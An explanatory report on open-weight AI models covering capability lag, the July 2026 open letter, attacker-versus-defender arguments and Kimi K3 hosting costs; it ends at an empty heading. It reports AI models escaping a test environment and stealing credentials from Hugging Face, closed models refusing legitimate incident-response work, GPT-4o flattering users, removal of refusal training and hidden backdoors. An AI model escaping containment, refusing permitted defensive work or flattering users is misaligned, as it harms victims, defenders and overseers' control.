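# Open-weight AI models as a way of spreading capabilities: benefits, compute limits and testing near the frontier

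## What an open-weight release hands over, and how far such models trail the best closed ones

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, billions or even trillions of them in a current language model, that determine how the model responds to an input. Training, which is slow and expensive, sets the weights through many small adjustments based on a vast body of text and other data. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it requires the weights, fairly standard software and suitable hardware. Anyone who has all three can use the model without paying to train it.

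The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or a paid interface for programmers, and the developer decides what they may do with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, classifies a model as open or closed by whether its weights are available, regardless of what else the developer publishes.

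A person with the weights can do several things that a customer of a closed model cannot. They can run the model on their own machines, so no data goes back to the developer and the only running cost is computing. They can inspect its internal workings, which some kinds of safety research require. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning under their own supervision, but the owner of a downloaded copy needs nobody's approval. They can also pass the model on, altered or not. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that evaluates AI models, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the provider cannot change or retire a model that a business depends on.

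Developers usually withhold the training data and much of the training code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of "open source". The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also treats open weights and open source as separate things. There are exceptions, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Typically, though, people who download a model can modify it but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

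Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in their licences. Open-source licences may not exclude any group of people or field of activity, but many model licences do. RedMonk, a software-industry analyst firm, gives examples in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI put a more restrictive licence on its Kimi K3 model than on the earlier K2. Alibaba released a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the large one. The law is unsettled on whether copyright covers weights, so it is uncertain whether some of these licences can be enforced.

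Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and DeepSeek. The main developers outside China include Mistral in France and the American companies Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, and Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December 2026.

### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor it for misuse, screen requests with a second program, ban customers, fix weaknesses quickly or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access, so they don't work on a copy running on someone else's computer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai. A criminal group could do the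 same, and Z.ai would have no way of knowing.

An open-weight release includes some protection, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This protection is weak because, as UK AISI points out, a person who has the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

The second loss is permanent. Taking the files down does not remove copies already made, which people can go on sharing indefinitely. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can publish a safer successor, but the old version stays in circulation. By contrast, a developer that withholds weights can still publish them later. OpenAI at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, citing spam and offensive output among other worries, and published them nine months later.

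Many users want that lack of control. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, it asked closed models for help and their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to one of Z.ai's open-weight models, which it could use without anyone granting an exemption. Whether this lack of control is a defect or a benefit depends largely on who downloads the model and how capable it is.

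### Measuring the lag

Capability is usually measured against the frontier, the highest level that any publicly available model has shown at a given date. An open-weight model's lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and the open model matching it.

To compute a lag one needs a scale that stays fixed over the years, and individual tests do not provide it. Most of them become too easy within years or even months of their introduction, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes, so a 2024 model and a 2026 model have often sat different exams. The common remedy is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that CAISI uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

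p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As long as enough models and tasks overlap, the fitting procedure places all of them on one scale, including models that never took the same test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a scale of this kind, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he counts the days from T(s), the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the release's score s, to d, the date the weights became public. The lag is therefore d − T(s).

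Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the first closed model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December, when Raschka published his figures, the lag had grown to 93 days. Because T(s) is fixed, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release and 177 days before 3 December. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

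Raschka's older cases fall in the same range of roughly two to six months at launch, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The choice of starting date matters when the lags are this short. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October and offered it as a service while promising the weights for 4 November. The lag would be 52 days if counted from the announcement. Raschka's later date is the right one for comparing open-weight models, since K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model until then.

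In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the lag slightly differently and found an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Averaging over all days gives a fairer picture of what users of open weights experience than measuring only at release, when the lag is at a low point. However, Epoch's test of "significantly better" is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average rose to six months. This stricter rule is closer to Raschka's.

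Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from a different kind of data, collected by the evaluation group METR. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is four-fifths of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

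### Why the true gap is probably longer

Much of the evidence behind estimates like these three, all near four months, comes from tests whose questions are public. Developers can train towards such tests, deliberately or not, so the agreement between the estimates may be less solid than it looks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026, separated public tests from private ones. For each score threshold on 17 benchmarks, it recorded how many months after the first closed model the first open model crossed it. The gap was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones.

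Government testers saw the same pattern in a single model. DeepSeek's own figures showed its V4 Pro performing about as well as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, put the lag at about eight months. Estimates also differ for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied much the same look-back rule to another Artificial Analysis index and found a lag of 3.4 months, whereas CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

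Private tests also have faults, some of which exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups can slightly degrade performance. OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that it funded. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own hardware, checked the set-up by reproducing one of the developer's published scores, and still found the longer lag. A lag of four months is a reasonable estimate for public tests under a lenient rule, but six to ten months seems a better guess for work that resembles no published test.

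A general index also averages over skills in which the gap differs a great deal. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, mainly in English text. Mistral Large 4 totals 26.0 on it, Raschka notes, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how far apart two tests can be:

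| Test (per cent solved) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's own held-out tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The open models are ahead on the first test. On the second, the better of them solves little more than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. The third row covers tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it kept out of training. Ergo's lead over Kimi there deserves some caution because Amazon was selling Ergo, but its deficit of 15 to 20 points against rivals' closed models is easier to believe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and by six to seven months in hacking.

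All the methods above compare open-weight models with closed models that are on sale or at least have published scores, so they can miss models that companies keep private or offer only to a few selected customers. If a company privately reached Kimi's 337 points before 1 September, the true T(s) is earlier and the lag longer, as Raschka and Epoch AI both say. Anthropic, for example, declined to release its Mythos Preview to the public. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on building working attacks from known software flaws, against 40.7 for the best publicly released model and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. Outsiders cannot calculate how much such models add to the lag in general.

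It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate has risen slightly from an earlier figure of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Mozilla's fit suggests that the gap is shrinking, because the task length that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. The periods and tests differ, and a single strong release can move any of these numbers by weeks.

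On any of these estimates, abilities that only a few companies could offer at the start of a year may be publicly downloadable before its end, and the release cannot be undone. People disagree about who benefits in practice, what still limits users who have the weights (the largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer), and what a developer or government should check before release.

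## The July 2026 open letter and the evidence for its claims

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models, and promised to publish the weights. Four days later Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had also considered an order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left.

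On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot. Meta and Palantir signed at the start. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235, including OpenAI, which joined later.

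Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter, it published *Our position on open-weights models*, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

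Most of the signatories sell something that open weights make more valuable. They include chip makers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel), cloud companies (Amazon, Google, CoreWeave), firms that run open models for customers (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten) and businesses that build products on other companies' models (Replit, Notion). *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes some of the motives. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI, whose main products are closed, may have worried more about the government deciding which models a company can offer. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since cheap open models compete with what it sells. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

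Mozilla, which signed the letter, wrote in September that Washington had debated the ban and decided against it. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the administration was considering a milder measure, requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

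### Access

The signatories claim that startups, universities and public institutions can use open weights to build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Mozilla's 2026 report opens with three users that Mozilla believes could never have rented what they needed: a Māori broadcaster, cassava farmers in East Africa and a public consortium in Switzerland.

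The broadcaster is Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station used its own broadcast archive to build a program that transcribes spoken Māori. The team started with Mozilla's open DeepSpeech design, moved to a newer one from Nvidia, and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. The share of words transcribed wrongly fell from 27% to 10%. One new version scored better overall but no longer handled the local pronunciation of "wh" as "h". The station's language specialists held it back until the engineers had retrained it with more regional speech, which a customer renting a transcription service could not have insisted on.

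The farmers' tool matches PlantVillage Nuru, an app developed by Penn State University and several agricultural institutes. It uses a phone's camera to diagnose plant disease without an internet connection. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) found that the app identified cassava symptoms with 65% accuracy, compared with 40–58% for agricultural extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy to 74–88%. Its developers trained the model on only 2,756 photographs.

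These three projects are good examples of people getting AI that companies would not have sold them. They are weaker evidence for the letter's claims, because none depended on downloading a language model near the frontier. Te Hiku combined open software with its own recordings, Nuru is a small image model, and the Swiss consortium trained its own model on public supercomputers.

Most companies that build on near-frontier open-weight models, such as Airbnb and Anysphere, could have rented a closed model instead. Anysphere makes the programming tool Cursor and, according to PBS, acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. Open weights still benefit such firms by giving them a cheaper or more adaptable option. In a 29 July letter that treats such adoption as a security problem, Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models.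 That estimate looks high, because 79% of developers in Mozilla's survey used open models from any country, and most of those also used closed models.

Turning a downloaded model into a working product is also difficult. Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often named infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as obstacles, while 17% said the models were not good enough. Larger companies got closed models into production more often than small companies did, but company size made little difference for open models, so Mozilla blames poor tooling more than tight budgets.

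Hosting companies remove much of this work. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, describe a market in which firms such as Together AI and Groq run open models and sell the output. A small business without suitable hardware can therefore rent an open model much as it would a closed one, except that several sellers offer the same model and have to compete on price and speed.

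### Competition

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate the value of that competition using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to many models and handles roughly 1% of the market. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. In 2025 closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open ones and scored only about 10% better on the main tests.

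For each closed model, the two economists looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Where they found one, they multiplied the closed model's usage by the difference in price. Switching would have cut spending by a median of 70.6%. They then applied this to an estimate of the whole 2025 market for paid programming access:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion a year.

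Supporters of open models are likely to quote the $24.8 billion figure, which measures money that users did not save. Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid if they had been forced to use the cheapest closed model of equal or better quality, and the result was only $350 million to $1.23 billion. This is partly because closed developers also sell cheap models, so users could have saved some of the $24.8 billion without using open weights. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, and had published both results eight months before the letter appeared.

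The larger number also depends on the assumption that test scores measure what buyers care about. Public tests overstate how well open models perform, as the comparison with private tests showed, so a model that scores higher and costs less may do worse on a company's real work. Nagle and Yue list this among their possible explanations, along with the cost of adapting software to a new model, the wish for a supplier to hold liable, inattention and mistaken beliefs about privacy. They could not say how much each contributes. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, stresses that customers buy a service and that the weights are only one part of it. Banks and hospitals need guarantees about data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, which downloaded weights do not provide.

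Usage has since moved a long way towards open models. Taboga estimates from OpenRouter data that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, because total traffic rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August, seven of them Chinese. These shares probably overstate the change elsewhere, because people who choose a marketplace built for switching between models are unusually willing to switch.

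Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. According to Mozilla, open models handle about a third of usage and collect 4% of revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes a similar split, with closed models used for valuable tasks and open models for bulk work. A model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage, but this comparison is across models of differing quality, so it is weak evidence of what happens when two similar models differ greatly in price. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

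Open models can also lower prices for people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a closed provider must offer better terms once its customers have a credible alternative, even if none of them leaves. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years. Du also finds that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. That is roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. Better chips and software and competition between closed developers must explain some of this, and nobody has cleanly separated out the effect of open weights.

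At the top of the market, the evidence for falling prices is much thinner. Du found no steady decline for flagship models. Taboga's comparison of prices around the release of Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern:

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 / $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 / $25.00 | $3,753 |
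| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 / $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 / $6.00 | $640 |

The last column is the fairer measure because Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to finish the same tests. Kimi K3 was 29% cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher, but the cheapest model in the table is closed.

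The signatories also say that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Taboga argues instead that open weights shift profits within the industry towards whoever controls chips, computing capacity or customers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, even though investors had feared that efficient open models would reduce demand for its chips. When Kimi K3 appeared, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while Microsoft's fell by 0.5%. Other news moved markets on the same days, so these falls are only suggestive evidence. Users also gain. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses a model of the market (2026) to value software developers' benefit from the narrowing gap at 18% or 49% of annual spending on paid models, depending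 on how it converts the benefit into money.

Companies may not keep giving such models away indefinitely. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later returns. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Governments could also interrupt the supply. On the day of the letter, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open weights.

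Closed developers might also slow their open rivals by preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying. Amodei also supports such laws. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data.

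Taboga doubts that copying alone can produce a strong model for long tasks. Suppose the copy departs from its teacher's behaviour with a small probability ε at each step. Over T independent steps, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. After a departure, the copy faces a situation that its teacher's examples may not cover, so it may not have learned how to recover. If Taboga is right, blocking distillation would hurt open developers less than the accusations imply, although distillation may still account for much of their models' test scores.

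### Control

The letter's best-supported claim is that open weights give users control, and Amodei accepts it. The main advantages (keeping data private, fine-tuning the model and avoiding a provider's changes) follow directly from having a copy of the weights. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) adds that a car or rescue drone can run a small model on board, so the model keeps working despite network delays or a lost connection.

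Protection against losing a supplier became a practical concern in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, Forlini reports. Customers of a closed model have no copy of their own to run. Suppliers can also run out of capacity. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Once weights are public, customers can switch to another host, or run the model themselves if they can afford the hardware that a model the size of Kimi K3 requires.

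The signatories overlook some limits to the control that open weights give a company. Owning the current weights does not entitle it to the next version, and software tuned to one model is expensive to move to another, whether the original model is open or closed. The company is also responsible for securing, testing and monitoring the model.

Many companies misjudge the risk of using a Chinese model. A locally hosted copy sends nothing to China unless someone connects it to a service there, yet Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could still intercept their queries. A more reasonable worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. Local hosting does not remove backdoors, and since developers rarely publish their training data, buyers have to test for them.

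### Safety research

The signatories say that open models let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The claim about open models is true. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. They cite work by, among others, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

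Some of the most useful results concern open models. O'Brien and other researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from a model's training data, using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. This left the model with much less knowledge of the subject, and the protection was harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. To find out how hard it was to undo, they had to attack the finished model as someone with the weights would.

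But outsiders can find faults in closed models too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. External testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues also point out that several studies of how fine-tuning removes safeguards used the supervised fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. Full weights make such research easier and remove the need for the developer's permission, but researchers don't always need them.

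The signatories' comparison with open-source software does not hold for repairs. If researchers find a hole in a web server, its maintainers publish a fix, and attackers can no longer use that hole on any machine that installs it. Nobody can force such a fix on a malicious user's copy of a model. Openness helps people learn how to build the next model more safely, but it does much less about a dangerous one already in circulation. Amodei therefore has good reason to object to the word "necessarily" here.

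### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall the weights once they are released and modified copies are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition because, they say, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that if more people have capable models, more people will find and fix flaws.

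This argument is strongest when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. It therefore depends on the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If criminals can do as well with a stolen account on a closed service, withholding weights mainly deprives defenders. When a release gives attackers something they could not otherwise get, the argument holds only if defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.

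Amodei's counterexample is biology, which the letter never mentions. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the COVID-19 vaccines, as the best case for defence, and even then defence would take years. Giving both sides the same model would not close that gap, because much of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine, and a model can shorten those steps only so far. Amodei presents this as a worry that testing before release should settle. Still, the signatories' argument depends on defenders being able to respond about as fast as attackers, and they give no reason to expect that in a pandemic.

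The signatories' case is stronger for software, because the same skill that finds a flaw for an attacker finds it for the owner, who can often repair it quickly. They also gained an example that month from the attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent that stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The log of its actions held more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. When staff tried to use closed models to investigate, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours work that would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company.

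David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told his followers, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026), but Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. The developers of those models could have solved the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. Hugging Face also had engineers and hardware that a small hospital or a town council lacks, so its success is weak evidence of how much open weights help most victims.

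Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that its own closed models were responsible for the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had been running with safeguards removed and had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. This supports the signatories' point that closed models are not safe by default, but it doesn't show how much damage criminals do with open ones.

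Casper and colleagues present the more worrying evidence on that question. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are in circulation, and researchers have found others trained for malicious tasks. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and open release gives defenders no matching benefit against that crime. For hacking, the evidence so far shows that criminals can obtain unrestricted models, but not how many attacks succeeded because of them.

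Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, which gives defenders some help. Software companies could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before equally capable open models reach everyone. This head start helps much less if closed models refuse defensive work, as they did at Hugging Face, or if owners are slow to install the fixes. Weighing the two sides would require data on how people use downloaded models, which Casper and colleagues say is very hard to collect because no one can monitor the copies.

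## Running Kimi K3: the compute a downloaded model still needs

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after unveiling the model. The download is free and takes about half an hour on a data-centre connection, but running the model requires a machine that costs roughly half a million dollars to buy.

### Why the whole model has to sit in memory

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion for each token. In such a model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts. A small trained network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. In Kimi K3, each of these layers has 896 experts, of which the router picks 16 per token, and two shared experts that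 process every token. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a model with 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the full size.

All of the model's experts must still be held in the fast memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the computing. The router chooses experts separately for every token in each of 92 layers, so any expert could be needed next, and fetching experts from disk would make the model too slow to be useful.

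Most of the parameters take up 4 bits each, which gives

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

The published files are larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured them at 1.56 TB in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). About 0.09 TB of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters. Most of the rest comes from the attention layers, the shared experts and some smaller parts, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists as exempt from the 4-bit compression.

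The machine also needs memory for conversations. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the developers of a program for running models, reports that each token takes up about 27 kilobytes. In the simplest arrangement, each chip keeps its own copy of this data, so a conversation of a million tokens, the longest Kimi K3 accepts, would take up about 28 gigabytes (GB) on every chip.

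These are the smallest machines on which people have documented running the model:

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3.1 TB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB |

The first two rows are based on *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, another widely used program. vLLM also supports running the model on eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Eight B200s would hold 1.536 TB, slightly less than the size of the model's files alone. A user of Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face reported the H200 result, and Hyperstack reported the H100 result. The standard way of splitting the model requires a number of chips that divides both its 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The largest such number is 32, and 16 H100s have too little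 memory.

Kimi K3 runs on two servers with eight H200s each, which cost 3.76 million yuan, about $530,000, by 凤凰网's figures. Much of the press coverage gave a higher entry price. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommended 64 or more accelerators because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share a fast connection. Chinese commentators then priced that recommendation as though it were the minimum. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) put 64 B200s at 25.6 million yuan, about $3.6 million. 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) put 64 chips at 17 million yuan, with a power draw of nearly 45 kilowatts, far beyond a household supply.

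Kimi K3 runs slowly on the cheaper machines, though. The H200 machine produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, because H200s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and must expand the weights during computation. On 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, the vLLM team got 118 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and Kimi K3 checks them in one pass, raised that to 370. The cheaper machines also have less memory for long documents. Hyperstack advertises the full million-token context on its 32 H100s, but its log shows memory for only 140,352 tokens at a time.

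### Renting a machine or paying by the token

Renting avoids the purchase price. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 per chip. This spot rate was low because the company could take the machines back when it needed them. The alternative is to pay Moonshot to run the model. Its launch prices were $3 per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens (what the model writes).

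Suppose a business sends r input tokens for every output token and wants O million output tokens an hour. Moonshot would charge it O × (15 + 3r) dollars an hour. If a machine rents for R dollars an hour, the two options cost the same when

O = R / (15 + 3r).

At a rent of $64 an hour and three input tokens per output token, the break-even volume is 64 ÷ 24, or about 2.7 million output tokens an hour alongside 8 million input tokens. This is about 740 output tokens per second, day and night. The monthly rent is about $47,000, and the business would need 1.9 billion output tokens a month to justify it. 快刀青衣 expects small and medium-sized firms to spend far less than that on Moonshot's service, between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month.

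Older chips may not be able to produce the break-even volume. The H200 machine reached 147 tokens per second with 54 requests running at once. Even if we optimistically assume that H200s rent for the same $2 as H100s, 16 of them would have to produce 370 tokens per second to break even. Throughput was still rising when the test stopped, so better settings might close some of that gap.

Caching makes Moonshot's service harder to beat on price. A programming agent sends almost the same long text at every step, and a server that has saved its earlier processing of that text can skip most of the work. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for this repeated input and reports that over 90% of input in coding work is billed at this rate. At 90%, the average input price falls to $0.57 per million tokens, and the break-even volume in the example rises to 3.8 million output tokens an hour. A business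 can run its own cache, but Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* warns that a new cluster has different traffic from Moonshot's and may reuse much less.

The result is quite different on the newest hardware. In LMSYS's most efficient set-up, 32 GB300s processed 2,633 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output together, or 9.5 million per chip in an hour. Moonshot would charge $28 for that many input tokens at the full rate, or $5.40 at the mostly cached rate. Pricing every token as input undervalues the output. An operator saves money, before paying engineers, if it rents each chip for less per hour than the figure that fits its traffic.

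This holds only while the cluster is busy. A company that uses its machine a quarter of the time pays four times as much per token. Hosting companies can keep their chips busy by pooling demand from many customers, but few other businesses can. Most are therefore unlikely to save money by running Kimi K3 themselves, so their reason for doing it has to be privacy or control.

### Running, fine-tuning, serving and training

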